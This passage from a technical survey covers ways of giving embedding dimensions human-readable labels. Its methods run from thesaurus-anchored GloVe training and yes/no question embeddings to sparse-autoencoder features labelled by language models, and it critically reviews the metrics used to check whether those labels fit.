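Combining seeds with ratings helped in all 50 pairings of a category with a property. The gain was 27.3 percentage points in the fifth of cases where the seeds did worst, but only 1.7 points in the fifth where they did best. With GloVe, the combined axes were slightly worse for the formality and complexity of words, where the seeds already worked well. So ratings mainly help repair a bad axis. They also tie the axis to a category, because Erk and Apidianaki fitted size separately for animals and for other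 things. In a labelled vector, "size" should mean the same for every word, which would take ratings from many categories at once.

### Concepts built in during training

An axis through a finished embedding can use only the directions that training happened to produce. Şenel, Utlu and colleagues (2018), in *Imparting Interpretability to Word Embeddings while Preserving Semantic Structure*, instead assigned a concept to each dimension before training. They took 300 groups of words from Roget's Thesaurus, with headings such as "food", "warfare" and "government", and added a term to the quantity that GloVe minimises:

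$$J = \sum_{i,j} f(X_{ij})\Big[\big(w_i \cdot c_j + b_i + b'_j - \log X_{ij}\big)^2 + k\sum_{l}\big(\mathbf{1}_{i\in F_l}\,g(w_{il}) + \mathbf{1}_{j\in F_l}\,g(c_{jl})\big)\Big]$$

The squared part is ordinary GloVe, which moves the dot product of a word vector $w_i$ and a neighbour vector $c_j$ towards the logarithm of $X_{ij}$, the number of times the two words occur together. The $b$'s are adjustable constants, and $f$ limits the influence of rare pairs. In the new part, $F_l$ is the group of words for dimension $l$, and $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 for members of the group and 0 for other words. The function $g$ falls as its input rises, so a food word with a low value in the food dimension adds to the loss. This term depends on single entries rather than dot products, so rotating the vectors would change it, which gives the axes a fixed meaning.

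The groups contain 16,242 of the 287,847 words in the vocabulary, but words outside the groups also got high values in related dimensions. "Guerrilla" and "insurgency", for example, got high values for warfare because they occur near words in that group. The same effect causes errors. The top word for taste is "polish", followed closely by "kraków" and "warsaw", because the lower-cased training text doesn't distinguish the verb from the nationality.

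Five people then took an intruder test, picking the one word out of five that did not belong with a dimension's top words. They found 71% of the intruders, compared with 28% with ordinary GloVe and 20% by guessing. This shows that the top words belong together, but not that they match the assigned concept. The average correlation with human similarity ratings rose from 0.552 to 0.579, and accuracy on analogies barely changed.

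A comparison in the same paper shows the advantage of intervening during training. Şenel and colleagues also projected finished GloVe vectors onto the average vector of each thesaurus group. By an automatic score, the result was about as interpretable as the specially trained embedding, but accuracy on analogies of meaning fell from 79% to 12%.

Half of each dimension remained unused, since only high values had a meaning. Şenel, Şahinuç and colleagues (2022), in *Learning interpretable word embeddings via bidirectional alignment of dimensions with semantic concepts*, gave the low values a second concept. Their method, BiImp, fits 600 concepts into 300 dimensions of word2vec. The two concepts may be opposites, such as male and female, or have nothing to do with each other. (As printed, the training formula rewards ever lower values for the second concept without limit. Applying $g$ to the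 negative of the value would treat both ends alike.)

The table compares BiImp with the alternatives. The interpretability score is high when words from one of the 110 categories in the group's earlier work are concentrated at the top or bottom of a dimension. Like the intruder test, it doesn't measure whether those words fit the dimension's assigned label.

| Embedding | Interpretability, high end / low end | Analogies of meaning | Analogies of grammar | Word similarity |
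|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 12.8 / 12.9 | 79.9 | 67.6 | 60.7 |
| POLAR, 500 axes, same vectors | 23.9 / 20.8 | 70.5 | 56.1 | 54.9 |
| One concept per dimension (GloVe) | 57.5 / 11.4 | 80.2 | 63.4 | 56.9 |
| BiImp, weight up to 0.2 | up to 42.0 / 46.8 | 79.7 | 66.3 | 60.3 |
| BiImp with a gender dimension, weight 1 | 54.3 / 58.5 | 73.3 | 45.6 | 48.9 |

The weight sets how strongly training favours the concepts, and the fourth row averages quality over weights from 0.025 to 0.2. The conclusion by Şenel and colleagues that BiImp makes embeddings interpretable without hurting performance holds for small weights, but accuracy on grammatical analogies falls by 22 points at the weight that gives the clearest dimensions.

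Putting two unrelated concepts in one dimension also makes its values harder to interpret. If high values mean food and low values mean warfare, a word with a value near zero may be related to neither or both. Averaging over a category makes this worse, because its food words and war words would cancel out. This is less of a problem with opposites, because the middle of the scale has its own meaning.

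A lighter method suits someone who needs only one or two labelled dimensions. In *Interpretable Word Embeddings via Informative Priors*, Hurtado Bodell, Arvidsson and Magnusson (2019) train an embedding in which each number has a prior that specifies where its value probably lies. For a gender dimension, they use priors that keep "man" and similar anchor words very close to +1, and "woman" and its counterparts very close to −1.

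The strict version also holds the anchors near zero in every other dimension, which makes "brother" and "king" identical. The weak version leaves the anchors free in those dimensions and worked much better when there were many anchors. A third version fixes only the sign. Hurtado Bodell and colleagues tested the dimensions on a few hundred other words, counting how many landed on the correct side of zero. Their method generally matched or beat axes drawn from antonym differences. The exception was gender in speeches from the US Congress, where it misplaced names such as Madison and Jordan, which are also the names of a president and a country. They did not run similarity or analogy tests, so how much the method harms the rest of the embedding is unknown.

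The method also extends to embeddings that change over time. In the Congress speeches, "September" became sharply more negative between 1999 and 2001. The shift begins before the September 11 attacks because the model smooths changes from one year to the next, so readers could mistake the early part for a real change in language.

Words themselves can serve as the chosen concepts. Templeton (2021), in *Word Equations*, rewrites each dense vector $v$ as a mixture of about 3,000 word vectors and 11 grammatical ones. With these vectors as the rows of $B$, the mixture $s$ minimises

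$$\|v - sB\|^2 + \alpha\sum_i |s_i|$$

The second term drives most entries to zero, leaving about 20 at the setting Templeton used most. "Carbon", for example, becomes 0.79 × "nitrogen" + 0.3 × "fossil" + 0.13 × "wood" and so on. The effect on performance depends heavily on the task. Accuracy on analogies fell from 0.88 to 0.20, but a classifier that sorted film reviews into positive and negative did slightly better than with the dense vectors. In that classifier, the dimension "shall" counted in a review's favour. Its top words are "henceforth", "herein" and "hereafter", so it tracks a formal tone, and "shall" is a poor name for it even though the label was fixed in advance.

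### Dimensions as yes/no questions

A question can express more than a word or a pair of opposites. In *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions*, Benara, Singh and colleagues (2024) ask a language model a list of yes/no questions about a text and record each yes as 1 and each no as 0. They built these embeddings, called QA-Emb, to predict brain activity in three people listening to podcast stories, so they asked GPT-4 for questions that might be relevant, such as whether a sentence describes a physical action.

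GPT-4 produced 674 questions. For one listener, a statistical selection cut these to 29, which predicted the brain scans slightly better than an established set of 985 word-based features (a correlation of 0.122 against 0.118). For all three listeners, the full set of 674 questions did 7% worse than the best dense vectors taken from a language model.

Questions written from a description of the task tend to be generic, and many get a yes for nearly every text. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *A General Framework for Producing Interpretable Semantic Text Embeddings*, address this with contrastive question generation. Suppose the aim is to distinguish whales and dolphins from other animals. "Does it live in water?" also fits sharks, and "Is it a mammal?" also fits giraffes. Among these animals, "Does it hunt by echolocation?" fits only the whales and dolphins, and it would also fit bats,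 which were not in the example.

To get such questions, Sun and colleagues first cluster a large collection of texts using an ordinary dense embedding. For each cluster, they show a language model some of its texts, some from neighbouring clusters and some from elsewhere. The model must write questions with a yes for all the cluster's texts and a no for all the others. It doesn't always succeed, so it then answers each question for a fresh sample, and the question gets the score

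$$\text{quality} = \frac{\text{yes answers inside the cluster}}{\text{texts sampled inside}} - \frac{\text{yes answers outside}}{\text{texts sampled outside}}$$

A question answered yes for four of five texts inside the group and one of five outside it scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If two questions mean nearly the same thing, only one is kept.

Thousands of questions for millions of texts would be expensive. Sun and colleagues estimated $244,551 for 10,000 questions about 8.8 million articles, using a cheap model of 2024. They cut this to $41 by having the language model answer for only about 1,000 articles per question and training a small network to predict the rest. The network takes the text's dense vector $e$ from an existing embedding model as input. For question $i$ it computes

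$$y_i = 1 \ \text{ if } \ \sigma(C_i(e)) > \tau, \ \text{ otherwise } 0$$

where $C_i$ is the network for that question, $\sigma$ is the same squeezing function as before, and $\tau$ is a threshold. The predictions matched 96% of the language model's answers. This is less impressive than it sounds, because most answers are no, and a network that always predicted no would also match most of them.

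The shortcut changes what the labels describe, because the small networks predict the answers from the dense vector alone, without the text. If the vector contains no information about echolocation but a lot about the sea, the network for the echolocation question may learn to predict yes for sea animals.

On sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, these vectors reached a correlation of 0.776 with the ratings, compared with 0.652 for questions written in the style of QA-Emb and 0.859 for the best dense embedding tested. The question vectors fell much further behind in search, scoring 30.3 out of 100, compared with 62.1 for the best dense embedding and 48.0 for BM25, an old method that matches words.

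Sun and colleagues also propose a measure, cognitive load, of how much a person must read to understand why two texts are similar. It is the number of questions answered yes for both texts, which equals the dot product of their vectors. It averaged 449, compared with 1,467 for the generic questions, but 449 is still more than anyone would read to compare two sentences.

### Replacing specific questions with general ones

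Oda and colleagues arrange the questions in levels so that a reader can see a few general ones instead of many specific ones. They divide about 6.8 million texts into 40 clusters, split each cluster into five, and repeat the split twice more. Contrastive generation then produces ten questions per cluster at every level. After they remove near-duplicates, 861 questions remain at level 2, 3,462 at level 3 and 13,914 at level 4.

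Each question gets a more general parent question from the level above. A language model turns the questions into statements, and a second model estimates the probability that the specific statement implies each general one from the parent cluster. The general question with the highest probability becomes the parent. The embedding still uses the specific questions, so its quality doesn't change, but a reader sees only their parents, each listed once.

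The table compares the levels at a threshold of 0.5 with a single division into 5,000 clusters, as in the method of Sun and colleagues. All scores are out of 100.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Single division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters | 40 | 200 | 1,000 | 4,996 | 5,000 |
| Sentence similarity | 66.9 | 74.3 | 78.8 | 79.3 | 79.3 |
| Clustering | 26.3 | 32.6 | 36.9 | 38.0 | 38.2 |
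| Search | 6.4 | 16.7 | 27.3 | 31.6 | 30.9 |

Level 3 has a quarter as many questions as level 4 and does almost as well on similarity and clustering. Oda and colleagues consider it the best balance. Search depends more on the specific questions, probably because it has to separate texts on the same subject. General questions do better when there are few questions and the threshold is high. With a threshold of 0.7 and equal numbers of questions, the upper levels tended to do better, because the answer to most specific questions is then no for almost every text.

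A yes to the specific question does not always imply a yes to the general question that replaces it. For many pairs of levels, the model gave the implication a probability above 50% in just over two thirds of cases. The same model had also picked the parent questions, so the true share may be lower. In one example, "Does the article discuss physical or anatomical concepts?" replaces a question about health or medical conditions. An article about grief counselling could get a yes to the health question but deserve a no to the one about anatomy. The reader would then see a claim about the text that the system had not checked.

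For a whole cluster $V$, the cognitive load follows the strict rule mentioned at the start, under which a single no excludes a question:

$$\text{load}(V) = \big|\{\, i : v_i = 1 \text{ for every } v \in V \,\}\big|$$

Prediction errors make the rule even stricter. Suppose each yes is predicted correctly 96% of the time, independently of the others. A question that truly applies to all 20 members of a group would then stay on the list with probability $0.96^{20}$, or 44%. With 100 members, the probability is below 2%. Every lost question lowers the load, and an empty list has the lowest load, so a low load can mean that the explanation is concise or that there is none. Raising the threshold also shortens the list, while lowering it lets in answers that a person would dispute. Oda and colleagues did not test whether readers understand the shorter lists better, and they leave a fuller human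 evaluation to future work.

### What a fixed list leaves out

Unlike labels found afterwards, labels chosen in advance carry over from one training run to the next, so researchers can compare two embeddings label by label. A low value is also informative, because it means the question was asked and the answer was no.

But the list also limits what an explanation can contain. A cuisine has no opposite, so POLAR can place Italian dishes between hot and cold or hard and soft but has no axis for "Italian". A thesaurus has a heading for food but none for dishes from Naples. Contrastive generation is the least limited, since its questions come from the texts and nobody has to think of them. However, it writes questions only for groups that the dense embedding has already put together. If a category's members are scattered over many clusters, there may be no question about what they have in common.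 A researcher who suspects what that is can add the question. Otherwise, the researcher needs dimensions that come from the model itself, such as those of a sparse autoencoder, and has to name them afterwards.

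## Finding labels for dimensions a model has already learned

The simplest way to name a learned dimension is to sort the vocabulary by its values in that dimension, read the words at the top and write down what they have in common. Berend gives examples in *Post-ACL notes on the interpretability of sparse word representations*, a blog post written after a 2017 conference. The top words of one dimension are "coal", "oil", "food", "cotton" and "grain", which most people would call commodities. The top words of another are "harden", "darken", "pierce", "flatten" and "loosen", all verbs for altering something.

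Berend's dimensions come from sparse coding. Like Templeton's method, it rewrites each dense word vector as a mixture of a few basis vectors, but it learns the basis vectors instead of taking them from particular words. The weights in the mixture form the word's new sparse vector. In *Understanding the Semantic Content of Sparse Word Embeddings* (2020), Balogh, Berend and colleagues used 1,000 basis vectors to rewrite 300-dimensional GloVe vectors, giving each word about 53 non-zero values on average. No value is negative, so only the high end of each dimension needs a label.

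This way of labelling assumes that the top words have something in common and that words further down the list share it. In dimension 609 of the same embedding, the top ten words include "contiguity", "maghreb", "tchaikovsky", "maglev" and "snowboarder", and no label fits. Reading the word lists is also slow, and someone looking hard enough for a theme can find one in almost any five words.

### Matching dimensions to categories

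Ready-made categories can supply the labels that a reader would otherwise have to choose. Şenel and colleagues built SEMCAT, a dataset of 110 categories, for this purpose. They started from 168 word lists on an educational website and dropped those united only by grammar, such as adverbs, and some very specific ones, such as good luck symbols. They kept 6,559 words, all among the 50,000 most frequent in English Wikipedia. The categories have 91 words on average, which means that many words must belong to more than one category.

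They then trained 300-dimensional GloVe vectors on Wikipedia. For every dimension and category, they used the Bhattacharyya distance to measure how far the values of the category's words differ from those of all other words. Dimension 2 mainly encodes the sciences, so it could reasonably carry that label. Dimension 45 encodes housing, rooms and sciences. Dimension 6 encodes many categories weakly, so no single label would describe it well. Categories also vary in how many dimensions encode them. "Math" is encoded in a few dimensions, while "animals" and "tools" are spread over many, so even perfect labels would not give a short description of either category.

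Unlike dimension 2, most dense dimensions fit even their best available label poorly. Şenel and colleagues scored each dimension by its most concentrated category, as they later did for BiImp. For a category of $n$ words, they counted how many were among the $5n$ words in the vocabulary with the highest values on that dimension, or among the $5n$ with the lowest. The average was 12.0% of the category's words, compared with 5.1% for vectors of random numbers. Random vectors score above zero because the calculation picks the best result from 110 categories and both ends of the dimension. A second training run gave each category a similar total strength and a similar number of strong dimensions, though not necessarily the same dimensions.

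Instead of labelling the old dimensions, Şenel and colleagues used the measurements to build 110 new ones, one for each category:

$$\mathcal{I} = E_S W$$

$E_S$ contains the GloVe vectors, rescaled so that every dimension has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Each column of $W$ contains one category's weights, which are larger for dimensions that separate its words well from other words and negative where its words have lower values. In the new vectors, "soldier" has high values for "weapons", "jobs" and "pirate", although it isn't in the word list for any of those categories. The labels therefore indicate that a word is related to a category, not that it belongs to it. On the same test, the new dimensions average 71.3%, but that figure is inflated because the categories used for scoring also defined the dimensions.

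Word lists cannot represent a property such as negation. To study such properties, Karwa and Singh (2025), in *Disentangling Linguistic Features with Dimension-Wise Analysis of Vector Embeddings*, used pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, such as "The project is successful" and "The project is not successful". They embedded 1,000 pairs for each property with BERT and looked for dimensions that shifted consistently between the two sentences. Negated sentences tend to have higher values in dimension 544, but twelve other dimensions also scored at least 0.8 out of 1 for negation. They found no clear dimension for synonyms, as in "The music was calming" and "The music was soothing". The test can show that a property affects a dimension, but not what the dimension means, because it doesn't rule out that the dimension responds to other things as well.

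### Knowledge bases and planted markers

A knowledge base offers many more possible labels than a list of categories. Balogh and colleagues used ConceptNet, a database of common-sense statements such as that a poodle is a dog. They treated the second half of each statement as a concept and kept the concepts that occur more than 40 times. For each pair of a concept $c$ and a dimension $b$, they counted the words that ConceptNet links to $c$ and that also have a non-zero value in $b$. The score compares this overlap with what chance would produce:

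$$\text{NPPMI}(c,b) = \max\left(0,\; \ln\frac{P(c,b)}{P(c)\,P(b)} \Big/ \big(-\ln P(c,b)\big)\right)$$

Each $P$ is a share of the vocabulary. Suppose a vocabulary of 50,000 words has 500 words linked to "farm" and 2,500 with a non-zero value in the dimension. By chance, we would expect 25 words to be in both groups. If 250 are, the ratio inside the logarithm is 10 and the score is 2.30 / 5.30 = 0.43. The concept with the highest score becomes the label, together with any concepts that nearly always accompany it. If no concept scores above zero, the dimension stays unlabelled rather than getting a name that doesn't fit.

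Many of the labels are good. For example, a dimension with "maize", "crops" and "wheat" at the top got the label "farm, farmer". Words with two senses often appear near the top of two dimensions with different labels. "Virus" is near the top of one labelled "disease, pathology" and another labelled "computer, network, desktop".

But the score ignores how high the values are, so a label can fit the many words with small values and miss those with the highest. One dimension labelled "greek mythology, greek god" has the top words "porgy", "tchaikovsky", "bluebeard" and "falstaff", and Balogh and colleagues acknowledge that it is about opera. In another of their embeddings, the dimension with the same label has the top words "juno", "award", "gemini", "jupiter" and "emmy". They defend this label because Juno is the Roman counterpart of Hera, but Juno, Gemini and Emmy are also the names of music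 and television awards, which would explain why "award" appears there.

A label must also exist in the database. In Berend's blog post, the best match for the commodities was "AtLocation/house", ConceptNet's notation for things found in a house, and a dimension whose top words included "village", "neighbourhood" and "township" got the same label. Coverage is a greater problem outside English. In *Analysing the semantic content of static Hungarian embedding spaces*, Ficsor and Berend made Hungarian categories by translating English words from ConceptNet twice, once directly and once through a third language, and kept only the translations that matched. Only 1,848 of the 50,000 words in their main embeddings belonged to any category, and they warn that categories made this way can be noisy.

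A company with its own collection of documents may already have sorted them by subject. Gupta and Rao (2021), in *SEMIE*, use these subjects as labels. Before training, they insert an artificial word, called an anchor, at random places in each document. A complaint about a car's tyres, for example, gets the anchor "A_Tires". A document of $l$ words gets $\lceil \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 l \rceil$ copies, or three for a document of 64 words. Word2vec then learns a vector for the anchor as it would for any other word. Gupta and Rao adjust the vectors, convert them to sparse vectors, and label each dimension with the anchor that has the highest value in it.

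In the car complaints, the label "A_Seat Belts" was assigned to a dimension whose leading words were "webbing", "anchorage" and "limiter". In a set of Yahoo answers, "A_Sports" was assigned to a dimension led by "abuse", "hyperactivity" and "psychiatric", although "A_Health" was available. Gupta and Rao nevertheless describe the word groups as highly coherent with their anchors. A larger problem is that the Yahoo embedding has 1,390 dimensions and only five anchors. Hundreds of dimensions would have to share each label, so a category's ranked list could be the same word repeated.

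### Sparse autoencoders

So far, every word has had one vector. A language model instead computes a new vector for each token (a word or part of a word) at each layer, based on the surrounding text. These vectors, called activations, are dense, and their individual dimensions are hard to name. The standard explanation, given in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026), is that the model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so each dimension helps represent many of them.

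A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an activation $x$ as a longer, sparse vector $a$ and then tries to recover $x$ from it:

$$a = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The first equation is the encoder and the second the decoder. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the constants $b$ to bring $\hat{x}$ close to $x$ while keeping most entries of $a$ at zero, for example by minimising $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i a_i$, where $\lambda$ sets how strongly training favours zeros. Researchers call the entries of $a$ features even before they have labels. If $d_i$ is the $i$-th column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, the decoder can also be written as

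$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i a_i\,d_i$$

This is the same kind of mixture as in sparse coding, with the $d_i$ as the basis vectors. The encoder computes the amounts for a new token in one step, whereas sparse coding has to solve a new minimisation problem.

The earlier argument about rotation also doesn't apply to an SAE. If we rotate every activation $x$ to $Qx$, we can replace $W_{\text{enc}}$ with $W_{\text{enc}}Q^{\top}$ and rotate the decoder's output by $Q$ to get exactly the same features with the same error. The features therefore don't depend on the model's arbitrary axes. Rotating $a$ itself would generally make it less sparse, which training penalises. The features still need names, however.

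### Having a language model write the labels

An SAE can have millions of features, too many for people to label by hand. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) used a language model to label them. They ran 10 million tokens of text through a model and its SAE and recorded where each feature was active (above zero). For each feature, they then gave a second model, Llama 3.1 70B, a set of 40 excerpts, each 32 tokens long, with the tokens where the feature was active marked. They asked it what the excerpts had in common. They estimated that labelling a million features this way would cost $200.

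The label depends on which excerpts are chosen. Paulo and colleagues found that using only the strongest examples often leads to a concise label that doesn't fit the weaker ones, while sampling evenly across all strengths can lead to one that is too broad to be informative. Short excerpts also can't show patterns that span longer passages. Some features are rarely active. In one SAE with 131,000 features, 15% were never active in 10 million tokens of text, though this fell to 1% with text closer to the model's training data.

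The method assumes that the meaning of a feature is visible in the text that activates it, which isn't always true. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that activated in no simple pattern across the text the model was reading. Its effect on the output was much easier to describe, because it made the model produce words about reputation.

In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) use a variant with ten random phrases that activate the feature and ten that don't. They ask for the most specific and concise property that the first group has and the second lacks. The second group prevents labels such as "English sentences", which would fit almost any phrases. It is less useful against labels that are slightly too broad. For example, ten random phrases that don't activate the feature will rarely mention a cat, so they usually can't show whether the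 feature stands for dogs or for pets in general.

Other researchers have changed how the labelling model arrives at a label or the language it writes the label in. *SAGE* (2025) and *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) have the model propose several competing descriptions and refine them by trying new inputs. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) replaces free text with a small formal language, because free descriptions can be vague and inconsistent. The resulting labels were about as accurate as free-text ones and more concise. Consistent labels are useful in a ranked list, where a reader could otherwise mistake two wordings of one concept for two separate findings.

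### From token features to a text embedding

Jiang and colleagues used these features to build an embedding for whole texts. The company Goodfire trained their SAE on activations from layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B as the model processed a million chat conversations. The SAE has 65,536 features, and Jiang and colleagues found and reused existing labels for 61,521 of them. They suggest that the other 4,015 labels may be missing because Goodfire removed harmful features. Removals can explain only part of the gap, because McGrath, Balsam and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*, put them at about 3.5% of features, or some 2,300, including those that were never active.

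To embed a text, one runs it through Llama, computes the features at every token and keeps the highest value of each:

$$\tilde{v}_i = \max_{t}\; a_i(x_t)$$

where $x_t$ is the activation at token $t$. If a feature labelled "mentions of dogs" has the values 0, 4.1, 0 and 2.3 over four tokens, the text gets 4.1. Unlike an average over tokens, the maximum preserves a feature that appears in only one sentence of a long document. In return, a passing mention of a dog can count as much as a page about dogs, and longer texts have more chances to activate any given feature. For some purposes, Jiang and colleagues reduce each value to yes or no, which gives vectors of the same form as the question embeddings.

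Some of the labels describe how a text is written rather than its subject, a distinction that a Wikipedia title is unlikely to capture. When Jiang and colleagues searched for "model stuck in repetitive loop", an ordinary dense embedding returned a text that discussed such loops, while the SAE embedding returned one that kept repeating the same French words, because it has a feature labelled "model is stuck in repetitive output loop".

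Llama only processes the texts here, and they may come from people or from any other model. Jiang and colleagues used the same SAE to compare answers written by Grok-4, Gemini and several generations of OpenAI's models. A high value means that a feature of Llama was active while Llama processed the text. It is evidence about the text and how Llama processes it, but not about the internal workings of the model that wrote it. Grok-4's answers may have a high mean for "clarifies ambiguities" even if Grok-4 has no internal feature of that kind.

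The existing labels were not always good enough. When comparing two sets of texts, Jiang and colleagues took the 200 features that differed most in frequency and had a language model label them again, sometimes with quite different results. In the study of OpenAI's models, a feature labelled "poetic descriptions of dynamic natural phenomena" was relabelled, using examples from the answers themselves, as treating objects and settings as if they were alive. The relabelling came after the ranking, so it did not affect which features were chosen. Relabelling also means that one dimension can have different names in different studies, which loses some of the comparability that fixed labels provide.

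A learned set of features also doesn't cover everything. Jiang and colleagues repeated their experiments with SAEs for Gemma, a smaller model. The version with 16,000 features had no label that mentioned Croatian or Slavic, which is probably one reason it missed a pattern they had planted in Croatian texts. A larger SAE can fill such gaps, but its labels don't necessarily fit better. *FADE* (2025) compares Gemma SAEs with 16,000 and 65,000 features and finds no general improvement, perhaps because narrower concepts are harder to put into words.

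### Features with several meanings or none

Some labelling methods are likely to give a dimension with several meanings a label for only one of them, or a vague term that covers them all. A method that keeps only the best match would give GloVe's dimension 45 one of its three categories and drop the other two. Balogh and colleagues allow extra concepts, but only ones closely related to the best match. Jiang and colleagues use instructions to give a unified property rather than a list, where possible. Zhang and Wang imagine a feature that is active for both Socrates and Los Angeles. If it were labelled "Greek philosophy", that label could appear in the explanation of a set of texts about California.

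One remedy is to give a feature several labels. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, take 1,000 excerpts from the top 1% of a feature's activations, sort them into five clusters with a sentence embedding, and have a language model label each cluster. For one unit of GPT-2 XL that OpenAI had classed as possibly having a single meaning, the labels included quantities, personal experiences and the articles "a" and "an". There are always five clusters, so a feature with one meaning should get five similar labels. But the excerpts are up to 512 tokens long, so the clusters may partly reflect the excerpts' topics rather than what activates the feature. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), a survey, also raises the possibility that a feature stands for one concept at low values and another at high ones, in which case even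 a list of labels would not be enough.

Mixed features affect category means more if they also have the largest activations. Zhang and Wang measured each feature's share of the total activation on an input across hundreds of SAEs. The features with the largest shares were systematically harder to interpret, and more of them duplicated one another. A ranking by category mean would tend to put these features near the top, since large values raise an average.

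If a dimension has no nameable meaning, Balogh and colleagues' method can leave it unlabelled. A language model will usually write a label anyway, and Jiang and colleagues' instructions don't give it the option of saying that the phrases have nothing in common. Neuronpedia, a website that publishes features and their labels, includes the SAE that Jiang and colleagues used. Its automatic label for feature 45033 is "Burberry, Gebiss, ebikes, arbres", which lists a fashion brand, a German word for a set of teeth, electric bicycles and the French for trees. Readers can see that this labelling failed, but they couldn't tell if the label were a fluent phrase based on equally unrelated examples.

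## Checking that a label fits its dimension

"Burberry, Gebiss, ebikes, arbres" is obviously a failed label, but many fluent labels are wrong too. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) reports a manual check of 200 random Neuronpedia features, all from one SAE for Gemma 3 27B, a Google language model. For 155 of them, the texts that activated the feature most strongly had no coherent pattern. Only 23 of the other 45 had an accurate label, which is about one in ten of the features checked.

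Other SAEs do much better, so the figure is weak evidence about labels in general. It does show the need to check both whether the dimension has a recognisable meaning and whether the label states that meaning correctly.

### Finding the outsider

Word intrusion is the standard test of whether a dimension has a meaning. *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) introduced it for topic models, which describe a collection of documents by a set of topics, each giving every word a probability. Participants see a topic's five most probable words and one intruder, in random order, and try to pick the intruder. Most people readily pick "apple" out of "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", but can only guess at the intruder in "car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire".

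The score for topic $k$ is the share of the $S$ participants who find the intruder:

$$MP_k = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \mathbf{1}(i_{k,s} = \omega_k)$$

where $\omega_k$ is the intruder and $i_{k,s}$ is the word that participant $s$ chose. The intruder has a low probability in the topic, so it is unlikely to belong there, and a high probability in another topic, so people can't spot it just because it is rare. For a word embedding, one uses the values in a dimension instead of probabilities.

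In one topic that a model produced from *New York Times* articles, the top words were "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight participants chose "taxis" as the word that didn't belong. Someone reading the list with a label such as "politics" in mind might have missed it.

Chang and colleagues paid each worker 7 to 15 cents for ten questions, so with eight workers a topic cost between 6 and 12 cents. At those rates, testing all 65,536 features of the SAE that Jiang and colleagues used would cost roughly $3,700 to $7,900. Using fewer people is risky because individual scores can vary widely. When Şenel and colleagues gave five people the same 300 questions about thesaurus-based dimensions, scores ranged from 170 to 242 correct answers.

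Finding the intruder shows only that the top words belong together. Participants normally don't see the label, so the opera dimension could pass despite being labelled "greek mythology, greek god". Templeton therefore ran the test both with and without the label as a hint. The hint improved the results (p = .040), so the labels were informative on average, although individual labels such as "shall" can still be misfits.

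A dimension may also be coherent at only one end. *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings* (2022) applies the test to dimensions chosen to be as statistically independent as possible, and finds that usually only one end is interpretable. It also repeats the test with GPT-3.5 in place of the human participants and gets consistent results, though each question had to be asked five times with the intruder in a different position each time.

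### Below the top of the list

The usual intruder test uses only the highest values, whereas a category mean also includes moderate ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, extended the test to the whole range. They sorted each feature's activations into ten bands of equal size and drew four short excerpts from a single band. The fifth excerpt, the intruder, activated other features but not this one. They highlighted the active tokens in the four excerpts and random tokens in the intruder.

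The researchers took the test themselves on 56 features of SAEs for SmolLM2, a very small language model. They found the intruder 65% of the time overall and 78% of the time in the highest bands, compared with 20% for guessing. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores correlated with theirs at 0.85 and tended to be lower, which suggests that it wasn't finding patterns too convoluted for people to see. Accuracy was up to 20 points lower in the lowest band than in the highest, but still well above chance. For the most interpretable features, it stayed above 75% even in the lowest band.

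In another version, all five excerpts activated the feature, but one came from a different band of activation strength. Llama 3.1 70B picked out a weak example among strong ones 51% of the time. If the feature were either on or off, with a single meaning, the rate should have been close to 20%. So either activation strength carries meaning, or the feature's meaning changes along the scale. This is another reason not to label a feature from its strongest examples alone.

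### Replacing people with word lists

Şenel and colleagues designed their SEMCAT-based score, mentioned earlier, to need no participants. They reasoned that people interpret a dimension by finding a group that its most extreme words belong to, so a large enough collection of ready-made groups could stand in for their judgement. For dimension $i$ and a category $S_j$ of $n_j$ words, the score at the high end is

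$$IS^{+}_{i,j} = \frac{|S_j \cap V^{+}_i(\lambda n_j)|}{n_j} \times 100$$

where $V^{+}_i(\lambda n_j)$ is the set of the $\lambda n_j$ words with the highest values. $IS^{-}_{i,j}$ does the same for the lowest values. Each dimension gets its best result over both ends and all categories, and the embedding gets the average over its $D$ dimensions:

$$IS = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} \max_j \max\big(IS^{+}_{i,j},\, IS^{-}_{i,j}\big)$$

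Suppose a category consists of "violin", "flute", "harp" and "drum". With λ = 5, we look at the 20 words with the highest values in the dimension. If three of the four instruments are among them, the category scores 75. If a second category has ten words and four are in the top 50, it scores 40, so the dimension gets the higher score, 75. With the strictest setting, λ = 1, only the top four words count for the first category, and if "harp" is the only instrument among them, the category scores 25.

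The table gives the averages at λ = 5, using either all 110 categories or a random 30.

| Vectors | 30 categories | 110 categories |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 4.3 | 5.1 |
| GloVe | 8.4 | 12.0 |
| Built from category means | 30.3 | 51.5 |
| Built from category weights | 38.9 | 71.3 |

In the third row, a word's value on each new dimension is the dot product of its vector with the mean vector of one category. The fourth row uses the weights described earlier. Both scores are inflated because the categories used for scoring also defined the dimensions.

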